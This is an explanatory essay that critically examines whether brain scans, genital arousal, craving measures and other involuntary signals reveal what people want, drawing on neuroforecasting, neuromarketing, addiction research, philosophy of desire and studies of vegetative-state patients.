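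The more useful finding is that people switched their gaze between the images more often when they were unsure. The rate of switching predicted with 66% accuracy whether they were confident. The study proposes giving less weight to judgements that people seem unsure about, or sending them for a second opinion. How good 66% is depends on how often people were confident. If they were confident in 60% of their judgements, always predicting confidence would be right 60% of the time without an eye-tracker. Developers could also ask people how sure they are, which would take a second or two per image, so gaze is worth recording only if it improves on their answers.

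## Why can a few dozen brain scans forecast what a crowd will choose?

Brain scans are a poor guide to what one person will choose, but they have sometimes helped to forecast the choices of thousands of people who were never scanned. Predicting a large population's choices from the brain activity of a small group is called *neuroforecasting*. Researchers typically scan about 30 people while they look at advertisements, videos or appeals for money, then average the group's responses to each item and test whether the items with stronger responses do better in the market. Averaging helps because much of a single response is noise. Some brain responses may also vary less from person to person than final choices do.

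### Thirty people and thirty-six films

In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to support each of 36 documentary films that were raising money on Kickstarter. Participants saw a picture for two seconds, read a description for six and then chose "yes" or "no". They each had $5 to spend, and the researchers carried out one of their decisions, drawn at random. The campaigns were still running during the scans. Weeks later, 18 of the 36 had reached their targets.

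Activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted participants' own choices, but only accumbens activity, averaged over the group, also forecast which films would raise enough money online.

| Information used | Accuracy for participants' own choices | Accuracy for outcomes on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' ratings (plus their choices, for the internet outcomes) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
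| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

Ratings were by far the best guide to the participants' own choices, and adding activity from the selected brain regions did not help (85.7%). But the ratings and choices predicted what strangers would fund barely better than guessing.

The brain forecasts are less impressive than they look. For each region, Genevsky and colleagues used the moments when activity differed significantly between films that later succeeded and films that failed, if there were any, so the outcomes had already influenced the model that was supposed to forecast them. A second experiment, with 32 people and another 36 films, gave a similar accuracy of 61.1% for the selected regions. But 22 of those films failed, so predicting failure every time would have been just as accurate. The researchers compared their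 result with 50% and don't describe balancing successes and failures for this test.

In the first experiment, the type of picture a campaign used was a much cheaper predictor than brain scans. Campaigns whose picture showed a face succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% for pictures of text and 17% for pictures of places. A rule that predicted success for faces, failure for places and either outcome for text would have been right for 26 of the 36 films, or 72%. This overstates how well the rule would forecast, because it was based on the same outcomes it predicts. Genevsky and colleagues report that the accumbens result held after they controlled for the type of picture, so the scans probably measured more than a response to faces. Still, anyone considering paying for scans would want to know how well the pictures alone forecast new campaigns.

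### What people share

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain the difference between individuals and crowds with a simple model:

utility of an option for a person = value shared with other people + value peculiar to that person

One proposed explanation is that accumbens activity reflects an early emotional response that people largely share. In this account, the medial prefrontal cortex then combines this response with memories, circumstances and other considerations that differ more between people, so a person's choice depends on both the shared response and these individual considerations.

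Suppose that, across many chocolate bars, shared value has a variance of 1 and each viewer's peculiar value has a variance of 4, so peculiar tastes account for four fifths of the variation in how much a viewer values the bars. Suppose also that the accumbens responds only to shared value, and that the scanner adds noise with a variance of 9 to each viewer's response. Averaging the responses of 30 viewers cuts the variance of the noise to 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3. The correlation between the average response and shared value is then √(1 ÷ 1.3), or about .88.

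In a very large crowd, the peculiar tastes cancel out, so the crowd's average preference depends only on shared value. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, the earlier formula relating correlation to accuracy gives these results:

| Evidence | Which of two bars the crowd prefers | Which of two bars one viewer prefers |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own brain response | 60% | 55% |
| Average brain response of 30 other people | 84% | 63% |
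| The viewer's own accurate report | 65% | 100% |
| Average of 30 other people's accurate reports | 89% | 64% |

The average brain response predicts a crowd's choices well but an individual's poorly. More scanning would hardly improve the individual predictions, because even a perfect measure of shared value would correctly predict one viewer's preference only 65% of the time.

However, the average of 30 reports forecasts the crowd even better than the average of 30 scans. Averaging reports cancels out peculiar tastes, just as averaging scans cancels out noise. So the division into shared and peculiar value can't by itself explain why scans would ever beat reports.

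One possible explanation is that the 30 people share tastes that the crowd lacks. For example, they might all be students at one university where dark chocolate is fashionable. Averaging over more of these students would not remove the bias. If the bias adds a variance of 1 to the reports but doesn't affect accumbens activity, the accuracy of the averaged reports falls from 89% to 74%, and the scans forecast better than the reports. This explanation therefore depends on whether accumbens activity is less affected than choices by the peculiarities of the group in the scanner.

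### Forecasting people unlike the participants

Genevsky and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking people online to judge items that two groups had seen during earlier brain scans. One group had made crowdfunding decisions and was apparently the second group from the 2017 paper. The other had watched short videos for a study published in 2020. In that study, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, both brain activity and behaviour forecast how long people on the internet watched a video, but only brain activity forecast its popularity. The 2025 results add information about how far the accumbens effect extends to different kinds of people, but they do not independently confirm the effect, because it had already appeared in both sets of scans.

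The paper's forecasts compare 36 film projects and 32 videos, and the published standard errors match those numbers. The sample sizes in its tables are easy to misread because they count people instead. They list 37 and 40 people scanned, and 2,956 and 992 online participants. The researchers analysed only 32 and 33 of the people scanned, after excluding some for moving their heads or not giving full demographic details. Having thousands of raters makes the estimate of each item's popularity more precise, but it doesn't add items to forecast.

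The researchers divided the online participants into quarters by how closely they resembled the scanned group in age, gender, education and other characteristics. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations an item's popularity rises when the predictor rises by one standard deviation.

| Whose preferences | Scanned group's choices | Scanned group's accumbens activity |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, all online participants | 0.315 (not significant) | 0.664 |
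| Crowdfunding, most similar quarter | 0.441 | 0.612 |
| Crowdfunding, least similar quarter | 0.275 (not significant) | 0.638 |
| Videos, all online participants | −0.071 (not significant) | 0.512 |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.065 (not significant) | 0.473 |
| Videos, least similar quarter | −0.189 (not significant) | 0.512 |

Across the two experiments, the scanned group's choices forecast online participants' preferences less accurately as those participants became less similar to the group (*p* = .012), while the accuracy of forecasts from accumbens activity didn't change significantly. We would expect this if accumbens activity were less affected by the group's peculiarities. But in the video experiment, the group's choices didn't forecast even the most similar people's preferences, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

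The coefficients also make accumbens activity look more predictive than it is alone, because they come from a model that includes medial prefrontal activity, which correlates with accumbens activity and has a negative coefficient. The published figures imply that accumbens activity alone correlates with the online preferences at about .47 for the film projects and .43 for the videos. Choices correlate with them at .32 and −.07. With only 36 projects, the difference between .47 and .32 could easily be due to chance. The paper's text also reports a *t* statistic of 4.09 for the accumbens effect in the video experiment, but its table implies about 2.8, which is weaker but still significant.

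Among the people most like the scanned group, choices accounted for 19% of the variation in the film projects' popularity, the two brain measures together accounted for 21%, and all three accounted for 36%. This is some of the better evidence that scans can add information beyond a representative sample's choices, although the researchers fitted and assessed these models on the same projects.

Genevsky and colleagues also measured how consistently each region responded to the same items in different people. The agreement statistics were .441 and .408 for the accumbens, both significant, and .273 and .198 for the medial prefrontal cortex, neither significant. The accompanying test statistics imply that these figures describe the reliability of an average over more than 30 people. By the standard conversion, the agreement between any two people is only about .02 to .03 in the accumbens and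 about .01 in the prefrontal cortex. It was .10 in the chocolate example, so real responses are even noisier, which is why researchers need to average them. These results are weak evidence that the two regions differ, since the paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference.

The researchers conclude that 20 to 25 people may be enough for a forecast. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the people they had already scanned, and the accumbens effect typically became significant with 14 people in the crowdfunding experiment and 23 in the video experiment. Because the full groups already showed the effect, these numbers don't establish how often a new group of 25, looking at new items, would show it.

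The online preferences were also a poor substitute for a real market, correlating at only .12 with outcomes on Kickstarter and .24 with those on YouTube in the original studies. Online participants chose between two film projects with no money at stake, whereas the scanned group had decided whether to give real money to each one. This difference may partly explain why the scanned group's choices forecast the online preferences badly.

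### Sixteen datasets together

A much larger analysis, *Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It pooled raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, covering 572 participants, 739 messages and 21,688 trials. The messages included health campaigns, film trailers, crowdfunding appeals and advertisements. The researchers compared brain activity with participants' responses, such as liking a message or intending to change their behaviour, and with each message's success among large audiences, measured by clicks, donations or views.

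Activity in regions associated with reward and with thinking about other people was correlated with success in both comparisons. It also helped to explain success with large audiences beyond what participants' self-reports could explain. But the effect was small. *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, according to the researchers, it was roughly equivalent to a *d* of 0.22 for large audiences, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If brain activity differed by this much between successful and unsuccessful messages, a randomly chosen successful message would produce more activity than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 56% of the time. If the figure describes individual responses, group averages could separate the messages better because they contain less noise.

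In an exploratory analysis, activity in emotion-related regions, by contrast, tracked a message's success with large audiences but didn't predict the response of the person in the scanner, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*. Scholz suggests that basic emotional and social responses may be more universal than the judgements people make later. Genevsky and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

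The findings about social regions are harder to reconcile with that explanation. Activity in these regions helped to forecast the behaviour of large audiences, even though they include the medial prefrontal cortex, which Genevsky and colleagues associate with individual considerations. Genevsky and colleagues allow that different markets may depend on different regions. For example, people deciding whether to share a news story have to think about how others will react, so social regions may matter more for sharing news than for crowdfunding. This is plausible, but the theory will be very hard to refute if researchers can choose the relevant region after seeing the results.

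The direction of an effect can also change. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* found that anti-smoking banners got fewer clicks when they evoked brain patterns associated with negative emotion. In the experiment with pictures of dogs, by contrast, the pictures that made people feel worst raised the most money.

Research on share prices shows why replication matters. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021) scanned 34 people while they looked at price charts for 14 real companies and decided whether to invest. Accumbens activity forecast whether a price would keep moving in the same direction, and anterior insula activity forecast whether it would reverse. The researchers preregistered a second experiment with 39 new people and different shares. They report that the insula effect recurred, but don't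 say the same of the accumbens effect.

*Neural signals predict information sharing across cultures* describes a more successful test. The researchers trained models on data from an earlier study, preregistered them and applied them to new data. The models explained more of the variation in how widely people shared information than self-reports alone did, and brain activity predicted sharing more reliably across cultures than self-reports did. Because they had already fixed the models, the researchers couldn't choose a brain region or formula to suit the new results, so the study is stronger evidence for neuroforecasting than one that picks its best predictor after seeing the results.

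### From the crowd back to one person

If accumbens activity mainly reflects what people have in common, it may forecast markets *because* it leaves out how one person's preferences differ from another's. Such a signal would help a company decide which advertisement to broadcast, but it would be a bad reason to tell a particular viewer that they are wrong about what they want.

Suppose a viewer says they don't want a chocolate bar, but their accumbens responds strongly to an advertisement for it. If most people's accumbens responds strongly to that advertisement whether or not they want the bar, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the response gives almost no reason to doubt the viewer. The response might still indicate that the advertisement will sell a lot of chocolate to other people.

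Accumbens activity helped predict participants' own crowdfunding choices, but this doesn't establish that it contains information about individual tastes. A purely shared signal would also predict individual choices slightly better than chance, as it did in the chocolate example, because everyone's preferences depend partly on shared value. A researcher could separate the two possibilities by testing whether a person's own response to a film predicts their choice better than the other participants' average response to the same film. If it doesn't, the signal reflects the film's general appeal.

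By the same reasoning, when self-reports fail to forecast a market, that failure isn't evidence that people are mistaken or dishonest about what they want. In the first crowdfunding experiment, participants' ratings predicted their own choices with 86.4% accuracy but were almost useless for forecasting the campaigns' outcomes. The participants may have reported their preferences accurately but differed from the people who fund documentaries on Kickstarter.

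### The evidence behind commercial neuromarketing

Marketers often make the opposite inference. Gupta, Kapoor and Verma (2025), in *Neuro-insights*, say that neuromarketing can reveal consumers' "genuine emotional responses" in place of potentially biased self-reports, and cite an estimate that the industry was worth about $1.44 billion in 2023. *Individual EEG measures of attention, memory, and motivation* describes brain measures as more accurate and direct than self-report because they are less susceptible to its biases. Van der Leij (2022), writing from the neuromarketing company Neurensics, says that brain scans can predict the success of a television commercial, even from its storyboard.

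The pooled fMRI data support the weaker claim that scans contain some information about a message's success that the same participants' self-reports lack. They don't show that the brain response is more genuine than the self-reports, or that scans let a company reliably pick the better of two similar advertisements, which is usually what it wants to do.

Publication bias may exaggerate even this weaker effect, since a correlation across 36 items is statistically significant only if it reaches about .33. Scholz and colleagues reduced one source of bias by analysing all the raw data in the same way. But the datasets came from the co-authors' own experiments, so any unsuccessful experiments that nobody contributed would still be missing. Companies may also have little reason to publish their failed forecasts.

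The problem is worse in small EEG studies. For *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, Yun, Heaton and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people watching 14 business pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*. They found that the left-right balance of alpha activity at the front of the brain in the first ten seconds predicted 497 online viewers' interest in a pitch, and how much money it would raise, better than self-reports and an analysis of the words alone. With 14 pitches, however, a correlation has to exceed about .53 to be significant. Yun and colleagues calculated that some of their tests had only a 37.6% chance of detecting a true correlation of .50, and they call the study exploratory.

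EEG researchers can also choose among many measures. *From metric to model* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared frontal activity in three frequency bands with how much people would pay for products. Only the gamma band gave a significant result, not the alpha band that Yun and colleagues used. In a study of film trailers, EEG predicted both viewers' preferences and box-office success, but *Your Brain on the Movies* notes that it explained less than 2% of the variation in either. *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* reports that there are still few neuroforecasting studies, and even fewer that use EEG.

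Even if brain scans do help forecast a crowd's choices, they may not be worth paying for. Researchers usually compare scans with the ratings or choices of the same few dozen people, a very small and often unrepresentative sample. A company could instead survey several hundred of its intended customers. In the chocolate example, 300 accurate reports from a representative sample would identify the crowd's preferred bar about 96% of the time.

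Real surveys can do much worse than that. The preferences of 2,956 people online correlated at only .12 with the real crowdfunding outcomes, so a large sample doesn't guarantee a good forecast. But those people were not necessarily the kind who support documentaries, and they had no money at stake. In a fairer test, likely funders would make realistic choices, and researchers would combine those choices with easily obtained information, such as whether the picture shows a face. They would then measure how much the scans improve forecasts for films not used to build the model. The crowdfunding experiments did not include that comparison, so a company can't use them to decide whether to buy 30 brain scans or a better survey.

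## When does arousal differ from what a person endorses?

Marketers who call bodily responses more "genuine" than answers are relying on an old idea, that the body is more honest than speech. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. People can't easily fake bodily responses such as sweating or sexual arousal.
2. A response that people can't easily fake reveals what they really want.
3. So when a person's bodily response conflicts with their words, we should believe the response.

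The first premise is roughly true, but more so for some responses than others. Anyone can smile on purpose. Genital responses are harder to control, but Laan, Scholte and van Stegeren (2006) found that men could suppress theirs to some extent when asked. People can also calm or excite themselves by changing what they think about.

The second premise, that an involuntary response shows what a person wants, is much weaker. The knee-jerk reflex is very hard to fake, but it doesn't show that the patient wanted to kick. Although a person isn't using an involuntary response to deceive anyone, it could still be a reflex, a reaction to a loud noise, or a response to something other than what the researcher has in mind.

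Suppose that 10% of people lie when asked whether they have a certain want, and that the rest answer correctly. A denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9. Suppose also that nobody can fake a certain signal, but that it occurs in 80% of people who have the want and 40% of those who don't, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. If the prior is 50% and the errors are independent, someone who denies the want but shows the signal has an 18% chance of having the want. If 40% of people lied, the chance would be 57%.

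The difficulty of faking a response matters most when people have strong reasons to lie. Among convicted sex offenders, for example, genital responses to material depicting children or sexual violence help to predict reoffending. But even in this group, a man may be horrified by his response and determined never to act on it. The word "really" in the second premise makes this possibility easy to miss, because it could refer either to a want the person has or to one they endorse.

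### Sexual response and reported arousal

Researchers have tested the agreement between bodily responses and self-reports most thoroughly for sexual arousal. Chivers and colleagues (2010) combined 132 laboratory studies published between 1969 and 2007, with 2,505 women and 1,918 men. Participants viewed erotic films or pictures, listened to stories or fantasised, and reported their arousal on a scale or by moving a lever. The studies usually measured men's genital response with a gauge that recorded changes in penis size, and women's with a vaginal probe that used reflected light to measure blood flow.

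The average correlation between reported and genital arousal was .66 for men and .26 for women, but it depended on how researchers measured it.

| Comparison | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All independent samples | .66 | .26 |
| Studies that tested both sexes | .66 | .44 |
| One person's responses on different occasions or to different material | .91 | .43 |
| Different people's responses | .62 | .29 |
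| Different people's responses, varied material | .60 | .49 |
| Different people's responses, arousal reported during the material | .44 | .30 |

Part of the low agreement between women's physical and reported arousal comes from the measurements. If a film arouses every woman to the same degree, the correlation will be zero even if every report is accurate. When studies used more varied material, the correlation for women rose to .49, which was not significantly different from the figure for men. Women are probably also sometimes aroused but too embarrassed to admit it, since those who feel guilty about sex are more reluctant to report arousal.

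The correlation between women's reported and genital arousal also depends on the sensor. It was .55 in six samples, with 97 women in all, in which researchers measured genital temperature, and .27 with the most common measure of vaginal blood flow. Concealment would lower agreement with either sensor, so it doesn't explain this difference. Chivers and colleagues (2004) had already warned that there was less evidence for the validity of the light-based blood-flow measure than for the measures used with men.

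Another possibility is that women are less aware of their genital responses. In two experiments, agreement stayed low when women estimated these responses or received feedback about them. In a third, very small experiment, agreement was much higher among women who attended to bodily sensations. The drug sildenafil (Viagra) has generally increased women's genital responses without increasing the arousal they report.

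Later studies also vary. *Breath chemical markers of sexual arousal in humans* (2022) found good agreement only in men. *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men* (2024) found correlations between genital and subjective arousal of .57 in men attracted to women and .43 in women attracted to men. It used films of both humans and other animals, and this variety may have raised the correlation for women.

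*Disgust versus Lust* suggests that self-reports reflect a person's conscious assessment of a sexual situation, including its cultural meaning, while genital measures reflect faster and less conscious processing. If so, a low correlation between the two doesn't show that either is wrong, because they measure different things.

The strongest evidence that bodily arousal reflects what a person wants comes from research on men's sexual orientation. In *Robust evidence for bisexual orientation among men* (2020), men saw erotic material featuring women or men and placed themselves on the Kinsey scale, which runs from exclusively heterosexual to exclusively homosexual. The difference between their genital responses to the two kinds of material correlated at .84 with their position on the scale. The same difference in reported arousal correlated at .92.

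The genital result is far better than those for most of the signals used in marketing, but it doesn't show that genital response is a better guide than asking. Nor does it show that asking is better, since a man who misstates his orientation may also misstate his arousal. The genital result covers 474 men and the self-report result 588, apparently because some men didn't respond strongly enough to the material. The sensor provided little information about those men, but they could still report their own arousal.

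### Why a genital response isn't evidence of consent

Some women have reported genital responses, including orgasm, during sexual assaults. In the laboratory, women also respond physically to depictions of sexual threat and to sexual films that they say don't arouse them. Chivers and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that vaginal lubrication is a reflex that evolved to reduce injury. This explanation is speculative, but the evidence that the response can occur during unwanted sex doesn't depend on it.

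Not everything sexual triggers the reflex, if it is one. In the 2024 study, women attracted to men showed increased genital arousal when they saw a man and a woman, or two women, having sex, but not when they saw other animals mating. So the response depends partly on what a woman is watching, but it is poor evidence that she wants to take part. Men can also respond physically without feeling aroused, and some experiments have increased men's erections without changing the arousal they reported.

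Arousal isn't evidence of consent, and even a sensor that measured desire perfectly would not measure consent. Consent is permission that a person gives or refuses, and people can refuse something they want. Someone may feel strong desire and say no because they don't trust the other person, have no contraception or have promised to be faithful. Someone else may freely agree to sex without being aroused.

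### Craving in people who are trying to stop

Research on addiction shows that a signal can predict what someone will do without showing that they endorse doing it. Vafaie and Kober (2022) combined 656 results from 237 studies with 51,788 participants. Each study measured craving or exposure to drug cues, such as the sight of a cigarette, and recorded later drug use or relapse.

| What researchers measured first | Odds ratio for later use or relapse |
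|---|---|
| Exposure to drug cues instead of neutral ones | 2.28 |
| Bodily or brain response to drug cues | 2.15 |
| Craving reported in the presence of drug cues | 3.01 |
| Craving reported without drug cues | 2.16 |

The overall odds ratio was 2.05, which means that the odds of later drug use roughly double with each unit of the measure. *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders* gives relapse rates of 40% to 60%. For a patient with a 50% risk, a one-unit increase in the measure would correspond to a risk of 67%.

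The true effect may be smaller. When Vafaie and Kober adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature, the odds ratio fell to 1.31, which would raise the same patient's risk to only 57%. In their discussion, however, they give the adjusted odds ratio as 1.03, which would mean almost no effect. They caution that the adjustment is hard to interpret when studies differ as much as these do.

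The best predictor was the craving people reported while looking at, handling or imagining something associated with the drug. A single question did about as well as a longer questionnaire. Bodily and brain responses did no better than asking about craving without any cue. These results come from different studies, so they don't establish whether bodily responses improve prediction beyond what self-reports provide.

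*Parameter Space and Potential for Biomarker Development in 25 Years of fMRI* (2024) reports that no measure based on brain responses to drug cues has been approved for developing treatments or for clinical use, although 24 of the 25 studies that used such responses to predict treatment outcome found a significant association. That success rate is suspiciously high. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real association, we would expect about 20 to succeed. Researchers may have tested several brain measures and reported those that worked, or left unsuccessful studies unpublished.

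Even craving isn't always a strong predictor of relapse. *Psychological factors predicting patients' risk of relapse after enrollment in drug use treatment*, a review of 45 studies, found only some indication that craving predicts relapse, and only for some drugs. For opioids, how much people were using at the start of treatment was an important predictor.

Even if a brain scan predicted every relapse perfectly, it would be a mistake to conclude that the patients had wanted to relapse all along and were insincere about quitting. Researchers who judge a decoder by whether people take the drug count each correctly predicted relapse as a success, even though the patient was trying to quit.

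The patient who relapses also chose to enter treatment, and perhaps to pour away the alcohol in the house. An economist who defines preference by choice might say the relapse shows what the patient preferred, but that definition gives no reason to count only the last choice. The prediction of relapse can also help the patient carry out the earlier choices. For example, someone who learns that a particular bar makes them crave a drink can take another route home.

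### Fear, outrage and thrill

Arousal doesn't show whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, so it can accompany opposite wants. On a roller coaster, one rider's heart may race from terror, another's from delight, and a third's from fury that an attendant left a child's harness unfastened.

Measuring valence would only sometimes help. The delighted rider may also be frightened, and may have bought the ticket for that reason. One reader may feel outraged by a newspaper column and value it for drawing attention to an injustice, while another feels the same outrage and wishes they had never opened the paper. A firefighter may be afraid of entering a burning building and still be fully committed to doing so. The fear inclines the firefighter to run away, but it doesn't show that the commitment is insincere.

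More specialised sensors can also respond to more than one state. One of the two common measures of vaginal blood flow appears to rise during anxiety as well as sexual arousal. Even a measure that responds only to sexual material doesn't show whether the person is glad to be responding.

### Wanting a desire and valuing its object

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) explains how someone can act on a want they reject. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A desire is *effective* if it moves the person to act. In his lecture notes *Free Will XII*, Holton gives the example of someone who wants to go to both Mexico and France. If they go to France, their desire to go there is the effective one.

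Frankfurt's central idea is the *second-order volition*, which is wanting a particular desire to lead to action. This is more than wanting to have the desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts who have the same physiological condition and can't resist their cravings:

- The *unwilling addict* hates the addiction, struggles against it and wants the desire to abstain to win.
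- The *wanton* has no view about which desire should win.
- The *willing addict* is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

As with the two viewers who crave chocolate, a sensor could give the same reading for all three, though only the unwilling addict has a reason to seek treatment.

Frankfurt also doesn't assume that people always know what they want. Someone may be unaware of a desire or sincerely deny having it, and can also deceive themselves about their second-order desires. A signal could therefore give a patient who denies craving a drink a good reason to reconsider that denial. But the signal would be evidence of the craving, and the patient might still want not to act on the craving.

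Watson (1975) objects to this account in *Free Agency* that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why the addict's wish not to be moved by the craving should have more authority than the craving. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, that desire needs a fourth, and so on without end. Frankfurt anticipates this and replies that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire, which leaves no further question to settle. Watson answers that simply refusing to go further is arbitrary. He adds that if the commitment gives the desire its authority, the orders of desire do not explain that authority. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles take up this issue by asking what it is to identify with a desire *wholeheartedly*.

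Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from *valuing* it, or judging it worthwhile. Roughly, a person's values are the aims and principles they would set out, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as part of a good and defensible life. Watson imagines a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash the opponent's face with the racket, but sees nothing good about doing so. We need only a desire and a judgement about the action to explain this conflict, not a second desire about the first.

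On this account, bodily appetites can be part of what a person values. Eating and sex are worthwhile to many people partly because they have appetites for them, and they would regard losing those appetites as a loss. Guilt does not always reveal what someone values. A person brought up to believe that divorce is always wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even though they now see no reason to stay in it. A sensor might detect the guilt, but the guilt comes from their upbringing and conflicts with their present judgement.

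Watson also points out that a strong desire can temporarily change what someone says is good. A patient might sincerely say during a craving that one drink would do no harm, and regret saying so an hour later. This is a reason to distrust the report, but the remedy is to ask again when the patient is calm. A sensor might help by showing when the craving has passed.

Bodily responses could still count against a claim about values. Watson accepts that we would have reason to doubt that someone held a supposed value if they were never inclined to act on it. Suppose a person says their friends matter more to them than anything, but never makes time for them and feels nothing when a friend is in trouble. A consistent lack of bodily response over many months would add to the evidence from their behaviour.

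Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Watson's account faces the same regress as Frankfurt's. Unless we have reason to think that people can evaluate themselves correctly, appealing to their values only moves the regress from desires to values. This matters here because a calm and sincere judgement can be badly mistaken.

### Huckleberry Finn's feelings

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a boy in the slave-owning American South, helps a man called Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes this is wrong and decides to turn Jim in. But when two men come looking for runaways, Huck protects Jim by leading them to believe that the man on the raft is Huck's father and has smallpox.

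Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), uses the episode to examine conflicts between sympathy and a bad morality. He stresses that sympathy is a feeling, not a judgement about what one ought to do. Nomy Arpaly goes further and argues that Huck deserves praise. Driver (2003), reviewing Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, explains that Arpaly sees Huck as responding to the right moral reasons even though he doesn't recognise them as moral reasons. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a related argument from the book, that acting against one's best judgement can sometimes be more rational than following it, because the judgement itself is so irrational.

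Some critics deny that Huck acts for moral reasons. Others say he may be blameless for failing to see that he should help Jim, but that doesn't mean he deserves praise. Even if Arpaly is right, the example supports the argument from bodily honesty less than it first appears to.

Twain describes Huck on the raft as "all over trembly and feverish" while Jim talks about being nearly free. Huck is trembling from guilt rather than sympathy, because he has just realised that he is to blame for Jim's escape. If he had worn a sensor, it would have picked up the effects of the same mistaken principles that he expresses in words. A researcher who trusted Huck's body over his speech would have had no reason to think Huck should help Jim.

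In other cases, the person should follow the principle rather than the feeling. Someone may sincerely believe in racial equality and still feel afraid when a Black stranger approaches. The difference from Huck's case is that his sympathy is a response to good reasons and this fear is not, which we can't determine by measuring how strong the feelings are. We have to know that slavery is wrong to know that Huck's sympathy deserves more weight than his conscience.

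Driver adds that some people feel tormented while doing terrible things. They respond emotionally to the right reasons, but this doesn't change what they do. A sensor might detect their distress, but they would still differ from Huck, who acted on his sympathy.

### Feelings that a person's words leave out

Signals might be more useful for questions about a person's own life. Another of Arpaly's examples is Emily, who has always judged that she should get a doctorate in chemistry but becomes restless, sad and unmotivated once she starts. Arpaly stipulates that these feelings are responses to facts that are good reasons for Emily to leave, given her other beliefs and desires, although she doesn't see them that way. Whether the doctorate suits Emily depends partly on what she enjoys and cares about, so her feelings can be evidence about it, whereas Huck's trembling can't be evidence about slavery.

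Emily could probably report her sadness without a sensor. This would be harder for people with *alexithymia*, who have difficulty identifying and describing their emotions and may notice a tight chest without knowing whether they are anxious, angry or ill. A wristband that recorded higher arousal on most days in the laboratory than on comparable days elsewhere could alert them to a pattern they would otherwise have missed. But they would still have to work out whether the arousal was dread or excitement.

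Paying more attention to the body may not bring a person's reports and signals together. In *Interoception and sexual response in women with low sexual desire* (2017), reported and genital arousal agreed only in women who scored low on a self-reported measure of "body-listening", the tendency to attend to the body for insight. Perhaps people who say they listen to their bodies don't always do so accurately, or they give more weight to other information when judging whether they are aroused. The result may not apply to women without low sexual desire or to other emotions.

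Before giving weight to Emily's unease, we would want to know what it is about. If it disappears when her supervisor is away, she may have a reason to change supervisors rather than give up chemistry. If it follows late nights and coffee, it may have nothing to do with the doctorate. The unease would be better evidence against the doctorate if it persisted after these things changed but faded when she did other work she found worthwhile. We would also want to know what happened when she acted on similar feelings before, especially whether she was later glad she had.

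Emily might then recognise reasons she had been unable to put into words, and change her mind. Or she might consider the same evidence carefully and still want the degree, just as a runner can want to finish a marathon despite the pain. Her unease would still show that the doctorate was putting her under some strain. On Arpaly's argument, Emily could be making a mistake, but anyone who claimed that she was would have to explain why the degree wasn't worth that strain to her. They couldn't do so by pointing to a stronger reading from the wristband.

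## What can these signals tell us about people who cannot speak?

Newborn babies and many people with advanced dementia or severe brain injuries can't say what they want, so families and doctors have to rely on signals. Some signals are deliberate, as when a paralysed patient blinks once to answer "yes". Others are involuntary, such as a baby's grimace when a nurse pricks its heel, and an observer has to infer what they mean.

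A deliberate signal is a form of speech and has the same authority, even if it takes a brain scanner to detect it. The listener may misread the answer, or the patient may have misunderstood the question, but both can happen with spoken answers too. An involuntary signal doesn't have this authority because the person isn't using it to communicate, so it can only be evidence of what they feel or want.

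### Answering by imagining tennis

In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a young woman whom doctors had diagnosed as in a *vegetative state* after a road accident. Patients with this diagnosis are awake at times but show no awareness of themselves or their surroundings. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. After the tennis instruction, her brain showed activity in a region involved in planning movements, and after the house instruction, it showed activity in regions involved in finding one's way. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

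Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" had triggered the patient's brain activity automatically. *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (Owen, Coleman and colleagues, 2007) replied that the activity could not have occurred without conscious awareness. One reason to believe this is that the activity lasted until the researchers told her to stop imagining (Graham, 2020, *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*). An automatic response to a word would normally be brief. The neuroscientist Lionel Naccache asked why a conscious patient with undamaged motor pathways made no deliberate movements. The Psychologist reported that he also warned against generalising from her to patients with much more extensive brain damage.

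Monti and colleagues (2010) turned the two tasks into a way of answering questions:

1. They recorded the patient's brain activity while he imagined tennis and while he imagined his house.
2. They asked a factual question, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to use one image for "yes" and the other for "no".
3. They said "answer" each time he should start imagining and "relax" each time he should rest.
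4. They compared the new activity with the two recorded patterns to work out his answer.

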